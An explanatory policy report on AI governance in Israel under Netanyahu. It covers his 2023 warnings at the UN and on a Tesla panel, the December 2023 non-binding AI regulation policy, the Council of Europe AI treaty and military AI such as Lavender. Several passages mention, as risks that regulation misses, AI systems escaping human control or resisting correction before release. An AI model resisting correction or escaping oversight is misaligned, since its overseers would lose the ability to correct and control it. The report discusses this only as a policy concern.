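# AI governance under Benjamin Netanyahu's government: the 2023 policy principles, the Council of Europe treaty and the National AI Directorate

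## Netanyahu's warnings about AI, and who makes AI policy in Israel

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's longest-serving prime minister, has led his present government since the end of 2022. It has published a non-binding AI policy for Israeli regulators (December 2023), signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI (September 2024) and set up a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office (2025). Netanyahu has talked about AI in public since mid-2023, sometimes as a danger and more often as a source of national strength.

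His gravest warning came on 22 September 2023, before the United Nations General Assembly. Most of that speech concerned Iran and a hoped-for peace with Saudi Arabia. Towards the end he turned to AI, which he called "perhaps the most consequential development of our time". People had centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, he said, and may have only a few years for this one. The dangers, in the order in which Netanyahu, in *PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*, listed them, were:

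- the disruption of democracy
- the manipulation of minds
- the decimation of jobs
- the spread of crime
- the hacking of the systems that modern life depends on
- wars driven by AI, on a scale nobody can imagine
- self-taught machines that "could eventually control humans"

Netanyahu listed the dangers in order of increasing seriousness. He described the first five as perils already in view, called the wars "even more disturbing", and put the machines last as perhaps the greatest threat. AI researchers usually call that last danger loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

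Netanyahu's proposals were much vaguer than his warnings. He said the leading nations, "however competitive", had to deal with the dangers quickly and together, and that world leaders should shape the coming changes responsibly and ethically. He proposed no law, treaty or institution, and he committed Israel to nothing. He also spent longer on the benefits than on the dangers, describing longer lives, robots to look after the elderly, no more traffic jams and an end to scarcity. He told the assembly that a handful of nations would lead the development of AI and that Israel was already one of them.

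### The panel in California

Four days before the UN speech, on Monday 18 September, Netanyahu discussed AI at Tesla in California with three people who knew far more about it. Elon Musk runs Tesla and owns the social network X. Max Tegmark is an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology. Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was then its president. The transcript, Rev's *AI Safety Panel* (2023), shows Netanyahu's thinking better than the speech does, because he had to answer people who disagreed with one another.

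Netanyahu wavered on whether AI could cause human extinction. Tegmark argued that when a smarter species arrives, the older one tends to lose control and then disappear, as the Neanderthals did. Netanyahu replied that the problem was "not really extinction" and turned to what would happen to human self-respect in a world without work. Yet in the same answer he asked why the others thought humanity was in danger of dying out. A few minutes later he returned to the subject and said that machines that outpace humans by orders of magnitude may not value human existence and may "program us out". Tegmark agreed, adding the condition that the machines would not share human goals.

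Netanyahu understood the argument, but it is harder to tell how far he believed it. Tegmark had said at this event that the task was to make sure "it's we who control the AI rather than the other way around". Netanyahu used the same turn of phrase at the UN in New York, so some of his wording there may have come directly from Tegmark's remark.

Netanyahu's sharpest questions were about rules. Tegmark wanted the most powerful AI systems to go through something like a clinical trial, in which companies must persuade independent experts that their products are safe before selling them. Netanyahu asked who would make the standards, and then whether Tegmark wanted regulators or legislatures to do it. Tegmark chose regulators, saying that scientists, with the government's involvement, decide which drugs Israelis may take, rather than members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Musk also favoured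 a regulator, which he compared to a referee in sport. Netanyahu did not say which he preferred, though he complained that social and political development was lagging behind the technology, like "having nuclear technology in the stone age".

Netanyahu was more definite about economics. He described himself as a free-market man who had helped to liberate Israel's economy, but said he stops "at the monopolies' edge". He thought AI was producing trillion-dollar companies almost overnight and concentrating wealth and power in fewer and fewer hands. Only a few countries have the data, computing power and talent to run large models, so he also expected the gap between rich and poor countries to widen and the world to become less stable. He said that if AI destroyed many more jobs than it created, governments would have to guarantee a decent living to people who could not find work, and conceded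 that this was an awkward conclusion for a disciple of free markets. Brockman replied that it was "far from obvious" that new jobs would outnumber the lost ones.

Netanyahu said his immediate problem was to develop a national AI policy, which he intended to announce "in a few months". He said its purpose was to improve transport, health, education, agriculture and production, and asked what role the government should play in that.

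Netanyahu had already raised this idea in June 2023, after telephone calls with Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said he would convene teams "in the coming days" to discuss a national AI policy, both civilian and military, according to JNS's *Netanyahu speaks with Musk, Altman, drafting national AI policy*. He also said Israel would become a global power in AI, as it had in cyber security. Musk had spoken to him about the dangers of AI as well as the opportunities, and afterwards publicly thanked him for recognising concerns about the safety of "digital superintelligence", according to United with Israel's *Musk*.

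In March 2023 Musk and Tegmark signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Near the end of the panel, Netanyahu dismissed the idea, saying "we ain't going to get it". He said the genie would not go back into the bottle, doubted that anyone could even slow AI down, and concluded that the only thing left was to "accelerate our own efforts".

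He did want international rules, and he was more specific about them here than he would be at the UN four days later. He said like-minded states should first decide among themselves which technology not to share, for security reasons. Industry and governments should quickly agree on ethical standards and "other regulations". The group should talk to the other powers only after that, and should appeal to their self-interest. He invited the panellists to Israel to continue the discussion with more of their colleagues and a few national leaders. Under this plan, an alliance would stay ahead and write the rules from that position, whereas at the UN he appealed to all leading nations.

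### The charge of publicity

Some observers thought the visit had little to do with AI. When Netanyahu went to California, Musk was facing accusations of tolerating antisemitism on X, and Netanyahu was facing protests over his plan to curb the powers of Israel's courts. The Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Elon Musk accuses George Soros of wanting ‘destruction of western civilization’* (2023), treated antisemitism as the main focus of the trip and called the livestream "sparsely attended".

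The Israeli business daily Globes was blunter. *Netanyahu meets Musk was pure public relations*, published the day after the event, described the conversation as an entertaining exercise in image-building with no real thread. It pointed out that nobody had mentioned Musk's possible investment in Israel in fifty minutes, though this was one of Netanyahu's stated reasons for the meeting.

That criticism concerns the one-to-one talk between the two men, which covered favourite books and the song "Hava Nagila", and it fits the panel less well. If Netanyahu had only wanted flattering publicity, he had no need to tell Musk and Tegmark that their pause was hopeless, or to question his own free-market beliefs. *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates* (Daniel, 2023) calls him "a remarkably level-headed critic" of the technology, though it focuses on jobs and monopolies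 and leaves out the call to accelerate. He could have been sincere and still wanted publicity. His statements about AI after the visit are a stronger reason to doubt his sincerity.

### After October 2023

Fifteen days after the UN speech, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The war that followed spread to Lebanon, Yemen and Iran, and became the main subject of Netanyahu's speeches abroad.

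Netanyahu's UN speeches show the change. In 2023 he built his speech on Moses's choice between a blessing and a curse, and applied it to AI as well as to the Middle East. On 27 September 2024 he reminded the delegates of that choice but applied it only to the Middle East, with Iran's aggression as the curse and reconciliation between Arabs and Jews as the blessing. Netanyahu (2024), in *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly*, mentioned AI twice in passing, once as a field in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might cooperate and once as a sign of the modern age in a joke about King Solomon. On 26 September 2025, Netanyahu (2025), in *Prime Minister Netanyahu's 2025 UN General Assembly Speech*, mentioned it once, in a list of Israeli technologies that friendly Arab and Muslim leaders could expect to share. He did not mention any danger from AI in either speech.

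At home, Netanyahu treated AI as a source of national power. In late December 2025 he spoke to Musk again, this time with Erez Askal, the head of the National AI Directorate, on the line. The Jerusalem Post reported that he aimed to "catapult Israel forward" and make it a world leader in AI. Early in 2026 his cabinet voted to build data centres faster, and he told ministers that leadership in AI would be "decisive in continuing to strengthen our power". He said in JNS's *Netanyahu* that Israel had to have it because the country was small and threatened.

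When Netanyahu launched the national AI programme on 9 August 2026, he again compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. In 2023 he had used the comparison to show how little time humanity had to prepare. This time his goal was for Israel to be a "global superpower" in AI, and he warned that those who could not keep up would be "left behind" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

English-language news since 2023 seems to contain no second warning from Netanyahu about machines escaping human control. He may have said more in Hebrew, which he uses to address Israelis.

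The audience surely explains part of the difference. A cabinet meeting about data centres and a launch ceremony are occasions for ambition, and few leaders would bring up human extinction at either. But the audience cannot explain why he left out the danger when he spoke in the same UN hall a year later, and it does not explain the talks with Musk very well either. The audience for a UN speech is also partly domestic. Eichner (2026), in *Netanyahu fought Israel’s case at the UN*, judged that Netanyahu aimed his speech of 24 September 2026 mainly at his own political base, 33 days before an election. So his emphasis did change, and the war is the most likely reason for the change at the UN.

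However, Netanyahu's position changed less than a comparison of September 2023 with August 2026 suggests. He wanted Israel to be an AI power from the start, and he had rejected a slowdown before he spoke at the UN. He later dropped the warning but kept the rest of his position, and his public statements don't show whether he still believes the warning.

### Who decides

An Israeli prime minister cannot make AI policy alone. The cabinet acts through government resolutions, numbered decisions that direct ministries and often give them money or deadlines. These resolutions are not statutes, which need a majority in the Knesset, and a later cabinet can replace them.

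Below the cabinet, AI policy work is divided roughly between the Prime Minister's Office and two ministries. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates between ministries and houses the units that a prime minister wants to keep close. In 2025 Netanyahu asked an expert panel under Yaakov Nagel, a retired brigadier general, for a national AI strategy and for advice on a coordinating body in his office. The National AI Directorate now fills that role. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology develops civilian technology policy but has no authority over the regulators in other fields. The Ministry of Justice drafts government bills and advises on what existing law allows. These two ministries wrote the AI policy of December 2023.

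Sector regulators hold most of the power to bind companies. The Bank of Israel supervises banks, the Ministry of Health oversees medical devices and the Ministry of Transport handles self-driving cars, each under laws the Knesset passed for that field. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the banking supervisor can set conditions, but the Innovation ministry can only recommend them. Netanyahu's question to Tegmark about regulators and legislatures is therefore a practical one in Israel, where regulators can already act but the Knesset would have to pass any general AI law.

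Netanyahu governed from 1996 to 1999 and from March 2009 to 13 June 2021. Naftali Bennett then led a coalition of Netanyahu's opponents until 30 June 2022, and Yair Lapid led it from 1 July until Netanyahu returned to office on 29 December 2022. Netanyahu inherited whatever ministries had begun in those eighteen months.

Netanyahu may soon leave office. In the election of 27 October 2026, his alliance lost its majority, winning 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats. The party of Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief of staff, and its partners won 48, and Arab-led parties opposed to Netanyahu hold the other 19, according to Scheer's *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government* (2026). On 6 December, Eisenkot told President Isaac Herzog that he had formed a government. The Knesset still has to approve it in a vote of confidence, as Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he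 has formed a gov't* (2026) explains, and Netanyahu remains in office as caretaker until it does.

Netanyahu's speeches show that he knew the argument for worrying about loss of control, and that in September 2023 he wanted the world to hear him make it. Neither the speeches nor his later silence on AI shows much about what officials were doing. When the December 2023 policy appeared, the war was about two months old and he had almost stopped mentioning AI in his speeches, so civil servants had evidently continued the work without him.

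Netanyahu had promised a national AI policy within a few months, and the December document came out within that time. But it dealt with regulation and ethics, whereas the policy he had described in California was a plan to improve hospitals, schools, farms and roads.

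## The December 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics

Officials could publish so soon because they had started long before Netanyahu returned to office. On 1 August 2021 Naftali Bennett's cabinet passed Resolution 212, a wide-ranging decision on the high-tech industry. The resolution put the innovation minister in charge of civilian policy on AI regulation and ethics, gave a team from several ministries 180 days to make recommendations, and cited as a model the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The Defence Ministry kept its own powers, so the policy work excluded military AI from the beginning.

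Regulation was one of several items in the cabinet resolution, which approved up to 550 million shekels for a first phase of AI work, including training researchers, a national supercomputing centre and software that handles Hebrew and Arabic. The Israel Tech Policy Institute noted in *Israel's New AI Policy* that two earlier expert reports had recommended 5.26 billion and 10 billion shekels, and that the government's tracking page still showed the resolution's budget as unallocated more than two years later.

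The Innovation ministry published a first draft of the policy, called a white paper, for public comment on 17 November 2022. Netanyahu had won an election about two weeks earlier but had not yet taken office. The draft already contained the most important decision in the final version, that Israel did not need a law specifically about AI, though the government should reconsider this as the field developed.

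In February 2023 Netanyahu's new cabinet passed Resolution 173, promising up to 500 million shekels between 2023 and 2026 for AI research, shared infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. The cabinet also told the Innovation ministry to set up a knowledge and coordination centre. Ofir Akunis, the innovation minister and a member of Netanyahu's Likud party, endorsed the finished policy on AI regulation and ethics on 13 December 2023, according to an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

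Netanyahu deserves some credit for the AI Policy, but not much. His opponents' governments commissioned it and published the draft, and civil servants wrote it. The policy came out on a minister's authority rather than the cabinet's, because Akunis said he would ask the cabinet to adopt it as a government resolution, but that had not happened when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its account. Netanyahu's ministers did keep the policy, though, and new governments often drop what they inherit. The Jerusalem Post reported that the State Comptroller, who audits the government, found that a broader AI plan the ministry drew up in 2022 was dropped because of the change of government. Bennett's cabinet had also drawn on a 2020 special report to the prime minister, who was then Netanyahu.

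### What the policy contains

The AI Policy is advice to regulators about AI in the private sector. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, in *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official English summary, started from seven "challenges":

- discrimination, for instance when a model learns from biased data or treats a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity
- human oversight, meaning when a person should be able to check or overrule a system
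- explainability, or whether anyone can give understandable reasons for a decision
- disclosure, so that people know when they are dealing with AI
- reliability, security and safety, which covers technical faults and deliberate tampering
- accountability and legal liability when a system causes harm
- privacy, since developers want to train on personal data that people gave for other purposes

The ministry called these "challenges" because it wanted regulators to weigh benefits as well as risks, and it gave counter-arguments for several of them. It argued that AI can reduce human prejudice as well as copy it, that requiring a human in every decision would defeat the purpose of many automated systems, and that explanations cost money and may expose trade secrets. Nearly all the challenges concern harm that a particular system does to particular people, and the list does not include loss of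 control.

The policy sets out six regulatory principles. It takes a sectoral approach, in which the regulator of each field decides whether that field needs AI rules, and of what kind. The ministry preferred this to horizontal legislation, a single law for AI in every field like the European Union's AI Act. It did not rule out such a law, and said the government should periodically reassess the need for one.

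Under the policy, regulators should also keep Israeli rules close to those of leading countries and match them to the risk of each use. A navigation app, for example, carries less risk than software that diagnoses patients from scans by itself. Regulators should move in small steps, using pilots and "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited trial. They should consult industry, academics and the public, and where possible choose soft regulation, which relies on tools without legal force such as voluntary standards and self-regulation.

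The six ethical principles are an adaptation of the OECD's:

- growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation
- respect for the rule of law, fundamental rights, dignity and privacy
- equality and non-discrimination
- transparency and explainability
- reliability, security and safety
- accountability

The Israel Tech Policy Institute pointed out that some of these are more goals than ethical principles, and the first certainly is. The wording is also cautious. People should learn that AI took part in a decision about them, and get an explanation of it, "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". The ministry added that the principles do not bind regulators or companies, and that nobody should use them to interpret the law. The second exclusion is stricter than it looks, because non-binding principles often gain some force when judges use them to interpret vague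 statutes.

To coordinate advice to a dozen separate regulators, the ministry proposed an AI Policy Coordination Center. Its staff would advise regulators, keep their rules consistent, update the policy and represent Israel in international talks on AI rules. Senior officials from the Innovation, Justice and Finance ministries, the privacy authority and other bodies would oversee it. Regulators would immediately map how companies in their fields use AI and would meet in a forum to exchange information, while a second forum would include industry, academics and civil society. The centre would also lead work on a risk-management tool so that regulators and companies would use the same terms when rating a system's dangers. The IAPP analysis noted that the centre would have many tasks but no power to decide or enforce anything.

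### A bank and a model developer

Suppose an Israeli bank uses AI to score loan applicants, and the system rejects a woman whose finances look much like those of people it accepts. The regulator here is clearly the banking supervisor, though a separate authority for capital markets and insurance covers most non-bank lenders.

Much of the law that protects a bank's customers is older than the AI Policy. Israel's inter-ministerial team on AI in the financial sector, made up of officials from the Justice and Finance ministries and the financial regulators, reviewed that law in detail. Its final report, *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* ("Artificial intelligence in the financial sector", 2025), concluded that the ban on discrimination applies whatever technology a bank uses. Privacy law also applies, so the bank needs informed consent or legal authority to process a customer's data in ways that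 infringe her privacy. The team treated the score an AI system gives a customer as personal information. If the bank bought the system from a software company, it can recover its losses from that company by contract, but it remains responsible to the customer.

The rest is advice, which the team said binds no one until a regulator decides that it should. The team thought the bank should give individual reasons mainly for important decisions that go against the customer, and only where AI plays a substantial part. Even then, close checks on the system's results could replace an explanation. A human would have to take part in real time only if the decision was high-risk, the technology mattered to the outcome and no other safeguard was adequate. The bank would make the initial judgment of whether its own system was high-risk. The team also drew up a toolkit for managing AI inside a financial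 company, including emergency shutdown procedures.

So the woman could bring a discrimination claim, but neither the AI Policy nor the finance report gives her a right to the explanation that would help her prove it.

Banking is also about the easiest case for sectoral regulation, since there is one experienced supervisor and, by Israel's own account to the OECD, five banking groups hold about 98% of the market. A company that trains a general-purpose model, one that can write, program and answer questions on almost anything, is much harder to place. Several regulators could act on some part of its business:

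- The Privacy Protection Authority could object if it trained on personal data unlawfully.
- The Competition Authority could act if the model helped firms to fix prices. Israel's submission to the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) stated that the maker of a model, as well as its users, might then be breaking the law.
- The Israel Securities Authority might have a case if a company offered the model to the public as an investment adviser. The finance team was unsure how the licensing law applies to systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and suggested that the authority consider a clarification.

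No regulator, however, seems responsible for checking whether the model itself is dangerous before the company trains or releases it. A model that could help someone build a weapon, or that resisted correction, would not belong to any sector. The ministry postponed work on "Foundation Models and Frontier AI", meaning broad models of this kind and the most capable systems of the day. The European Union, by contrast, has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

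The policy is also limited to the private sector, although an official who uses an algorithm to decide on a benefit or an inspection can do at least as much damage as a bank that uses one. The government was preparing separate rules for its own use of AI.

### Arguments for and against soft rules

The ministry's first reason for avoiding a general law was uncertainty. *Israel Publishes AI Regulatory Policy Document* (Ravia and Hammer, 2023) summarised its argument that AI has very different uses, people understand its effects poorly, and it changes fast. Experience has supported the last point. The finance team, for example, remarked that language models had quickly made policy papers on AI less relevant. This is also awkward for the policy, because language models are the kind of technology the ministry had put off addressing.

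Israel also has commercial reasons to wait. According to the IAPP analysis, high-tech companies produce 18% of its national income and half its exports. If Israel legislated before other countries, these companies could have to follow one set of rules at home and another abroad. Many have to meet foreign rules anyway. According to the same analysis, contracts with foreign customers would do more than the AI Policy to make Israeli companies behave responsibly. That is probably right about exporters, but such contracts do little for the woman at the bank, whose lender may have no foreign customers who care how it treats her.

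Critics reply that regulating by sector leaves gaps, and the finance team found one in its own field. The Israel Securities Authority supervises investment advisers, who need a licence, but it does not directly supervise trading platforms, where ordinary people buy and sell shares themselves. An AI system used by either could push customers to trade too often, because more trades mean more fees, but the authority could easily deal with the problem only among advisers. Officials tried and failed to close this gap in 2010 and again in 2020. A defender of sectoral regulation could say that the government should regulate the platforms, as the team recommended, and that a general AI law is a roundabout way to do it. That is a fair reply for platforms, but it works less well for general-purpose models, which have no sector regulator whose powers could be extended.

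The other main objection is about enforcement. The IAPP analysis doubted that most regulators had the skills or money to write AI guidance, and expected some to avoid enforcing it unless a statute clearly gave them the power. But old laws can cover more new technology than this suggests. In 2015 and 2016 the Israel Securities Authority used a 1995 licensing law against businesses that offered the public automated trading without a licence. Some argued that they were not managing anyone's investments, since a computer exercised the judgement. A court rejected that argument in 2019, reasoning that the judgement had to belong to either the customer or the company because otherwise no human would be responsible for it.

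Non-binding guidance works when binding law backs it. Israel has plenty of such law in finance and medicine, but very little for the developers of the most capable models.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute also linked the choice of soft rules to the government's difficulty in passing new kinds of legislation quickly. It cited the privacy law, which ministers had been trying to amend since 2011. Soft rules may have been all the ministry could expect to get. The institute still thought they could work for a time, provided that the government funded the coordination centre and later moved towards legislation.

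### What the government carried out

The coordination centre apparently never became what the ministry had proposed. Soon after the policy came out, staffing had barely begun and the money had not arrived. The cabinet had exempted the post of a senior AI official from the usual competitive tender, but nobody had advertised it. In November 2024 the State Comptroller of Israel's *National preparedness in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024) found that no government body had overall responsibility for a national AI plan. That criticism concerned strategy as a whole, so it does not prove that the centre was missing. The finance team's final report, from December 2025, is stronger evidence because it went through the policy's recommendations one by one and left the centre out. It did mention the new National AI Directorate, whose tasks include advising ministries on AI regulation to remove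 obstacles.

Officials did the most in finance, where an inter-ministerial team produced a final report of more than 200 pages. Its members described their work as a direct continuation of the AI Policy, but they started before Akunis endorsed it. CTech, an Israeli business news site, dates the team to the end of 2022, and Israel's Ministry of Justice announced it in *A new inter-ministerial team is exploring the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), nine months before the endorsement. The team deliberately proposed no hard rules for now. One of its boldest ideas would loosen the law by letting companies train AI on personal data without relying on consent, subject to safeguards. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande pointed out in *AI Use in the Financial Sector* that this conflicts with current privacy law and may need legislation. The firm also expected regulators to turn at least some of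 the report into binding directives.

In January 2026 the banking supervisor surveyed the banks about their use of AI, much as the AI Policy had asked regulators to do "immediately" two years earlier. The Bank of Israel's *שימוש ב-AI* ("The use of AI"), part of its annual survey of the banking system, counted about 70 applications of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Some 63% worked inside the banks' own processes, 20% gave customers information or service, and 17% were tools for employees. The banks also rated their own management of AI in seven areas, with averages between 2.33 and 2.74 out of 5. As self-assessments, these scores are more likely to be too high than too low. The supervisor judged this level of management sufficient for such an early stage, and said it would check whether existing rules needed additions.

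Privacy law has changed the most, and the change is legally binding. Amendment 13 to the Protection of Privacy Law took effect in August 2025. It gave the Privacy Protection Authority much stronger powers to fine those who misuse personal data, including AI developers, and required many organisations to appoint a privacy officer. A few months earlier, the authority had published draft guidance on how the law applies to AI, including consent and the collection of personal data from the internet. But the amendment grew out of a long effort to modernise privacy law, and would probably have passed without the AI Policy.

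Progress on the government's own use of AI was slower. In June 2026 Israel's State Comptroller presented answers from 70 ministries, hospitals, cities and other bodies in *המוכנות לאימוץ והטמעה של בינה מלאכותית בגופים הציבוריים בישראל*, a study of how ready public bodies are to adopt AI. These organizations were trying out AI tools, but gaps in budgets, purchasing, data management and national planning were holding them back, according to The Jerusalem Post.

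Israel still had no comprehensive AI law in 2026, and no government bill for one seems to have reached a vote in the Knesset before the October election. The closest bill was on cyber defence, and would put security duties on essential organisations and on providers of digital and hosting services. It passed its first reading on 8 June 2026, according to *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gornitzky. The Jerusalem Post did not expect the Knesset to finish it before 2027, with an election coming. The bill shows that ministers were willing to regulate technology across sectors when they thought national security required it.

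The AI Policy is good evidence of what Israeli officials thought in 2023. They knew that frontier AI raised separate questions and postponed them. The text doesn't make clear whether they considered the danger remote or had no answer yet, and it can't show whether any company changed its behaviour because of the policy.

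## The Council of Europe AI treaty and Israel's other international commitments

Israel signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on 5 September 2024, nine months after the AI Policy came out. The treaty will bind every state that ratifies it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, not including Israel, and is separate from the European Union. The Council opened the convention for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, and announced the first ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union.

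Fifty-seven states, the Council's 46 members and 11 others, negotiated the treaty alongside the EU. Most of them did not sign it that day, and two years later it still had only 21 signatories. Wrobel, in the Times of Israel article *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence*, wrongly reported that 57 countries had signed, including all 46 Council members.

Israel was one of the 11 non-member states involved and sat on the drafting committee as an observer state. It sent officials from the innovation, justice and foreign ministries, the Innovation Authority and the National Digital Agency, according to *Israel Signs International Treaty on AI and Human Rights* (Ravia and Hammer, 2024). The Council of Europe ordered the drafting after receiving an expert paper in December 2021 and adopted the text in May 2024, so Netanyahu's present government was in office for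 more than half of that time.

Digital Policy Alert's *Israel signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the Innovation ministry signed for Israel. Gila Gamliel, who had succeeded Ofir Akunis as minister, said the signature showed a commitment to responsible innovation and human rights and made Israel "a full partner in the creation of international policy". Deputy Attorney General Gilad Noam said that Israel had to stay involved in international processes despite the war and wanted to show its allies that it shared their aims. Both were thinking mainly of Israel's influence and reputation abroad, which is a legitimate reason to sign a treaty but has little to do with the dangers Netanyahu had described a year earlier.

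### What a party must do

The treaty places duties on governments, which then have to deal with companies. A state that joins must keep work on AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The treaty creates no new human rights. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) described its purpose as applying each state's existing obligations to AI.

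Under the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in English and French, the main duties are:

- **Principles.** The state must have measures in place to protect dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It should also enable supervised testing of new systems.
- **Remedies.** Where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority.
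- **Risk and impact assessment.** The state must have measures for identifying, preventing and monitoring risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and for documenting them. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use. The state must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.
- **Oversight.** At least one independent body, with adequate powers, expertise and money, must check that the state complies.
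- **Reporting.** The state must report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

The treaty's principles are close to those of the AI Policy because both drew on the OECD's. Its remedies go further, since it would require a state to provide for something like the explanation that the rejected loan applicant could not demand under the AI Policy. The explanatory report gives creditworthiness as an example of a use with consequences for human rights. But her lender is a private company, and the treaty's requirements for private companies are much weaker.

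The treaty is also full of phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where applicable". *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, called the criteria for assessing risk quite ambiguous and found it surprising that the treaty contains no explicit right to a human decision-maker. The analysis also said that vague wording could help the treaty cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. That is an advantage when the technology changes this fast, but it also leaves governments a lot of room to decide that they already do enough.

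Enforcement is weak too. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, and there are no fines or other sanctions. A state can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### Who and what the treaty covers

Under Article 3, the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If an Israeli ministry used AI to decide who receives a benefit, or paid a contractor to do so, the treaty's duties on remedies and risk assessment would apply. The treaty is therefore strongest on the government's own use of AI, which the AI Policy does not cover.

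For all other private companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and it can change that choice later.

The Federmann Cyber Security Center explained that this was a compromise after a hard argument. Many participants thought that a treaty that placed no duties on companies would defeat its own purpose, since companies build most of the technology. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that unclear scope would make the law less predictable, and that the private sector's importance made this worse. The case for flexibility is that it allowed countries with very different legal systems, including the United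 States, to sign.

Three signatories have so far declared how they will cover private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them directly, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The treaty record lists no declaration by Israel, which can still make one when it ratifies. Ukraine's option would suit Israel's AI Policy much better because, according to the explanatory report, such measures can be administrative or even voluntary. Israel could therefore ratify the treaty and keep soft regulation for most of its technology industry.

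The exemptions matter more for Israel than for most signatories. A state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, and the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If a system has both civilian and security uses, the treaty covers the civilian ones. Opinio Juris's description of this as a "blanket exemption" is therefore a little too strong. However, a government will usually be the first judge of what its security requires, and Israel's governments have long defined security broadly.

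The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so Israel did not need to negotiate for it.

The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very capable model and study it in the laboratory largely outside the treaty. Once the company released the model, its design and development would in principle have to comply. The exemption sensibly protects ordinary research, but it is poorly suited to the risk of losing control of a model, because a model that resists correction could be dangerous before its release. The parties do have to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research.

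### AI in war

Because the treaty excludes defence, it does not cover AI-driven wars, one of the dangers Netanyahu stressed at the UN. Israel's army was by then at the centre of the debate about AI in warfare. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that six Israeli intelligence officers had described to him a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

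The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. In both accounts a human approves the strike. The more important dispute is over how much that human checks, and outsiders cannot settle it because the officers are anonymous and the army's records are secret.

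Israel was also cautious about international rules on such weapons. In December 2023, three months after Netanyahu's warning, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The resolution stressed that the matter was urgent and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, but it did not ban anything. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with Israel among 11 countries that abstained. Supporting the resolution would have been an easy way for Israel to act on the warning, although Israel did not vote against it, and a country at war has obvious reasons to avoid limits on its weapons.

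### Signed but not ratified

The Framework Convention is not yet in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify it, and it takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Albania was the latest to sign, in June. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gave the same totals in September, and there is no sign of another ratification since.

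Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. If the last of the four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Israel has signed the Council of Europe AI treaty but has not ratified it. Customary international law, as set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, bars a state in this position from acting to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This obligation is limited and does not require Israel to pass a law, set up an oversight body, report to anyone or give a rejected applicant a remedy.

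The cabinet would decide whether to ratify the treaty, normally after laying it before the Knesset. Israeli courts do not generally apply a treaty as domestic law until legislation incorporates it, so the practical effect would depend on what ministers and the Knesset did next. They might not have to do much, because the treaty lets a state "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that existing laws, court decisions and non-binding guidance can all count. Israel could point to its laws on discrimination and privacy, and it would not need cross-sector AI legislation.

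Some duties would be harder to meet with what Israel already has. The oversight body would need independence and real powers, so the coordination centre proposed in the AI Policy would not qualify. The Privacy Protection Authority has stronger powers, but it deals with personal data, while the treaty also covers equality, democratic processes and the reliability of AI systems. Public bodies would have to give people enough information to contest important decisions made with AI, which the AI Policy does not require. Israel could not opt out of these duties, because the treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states.

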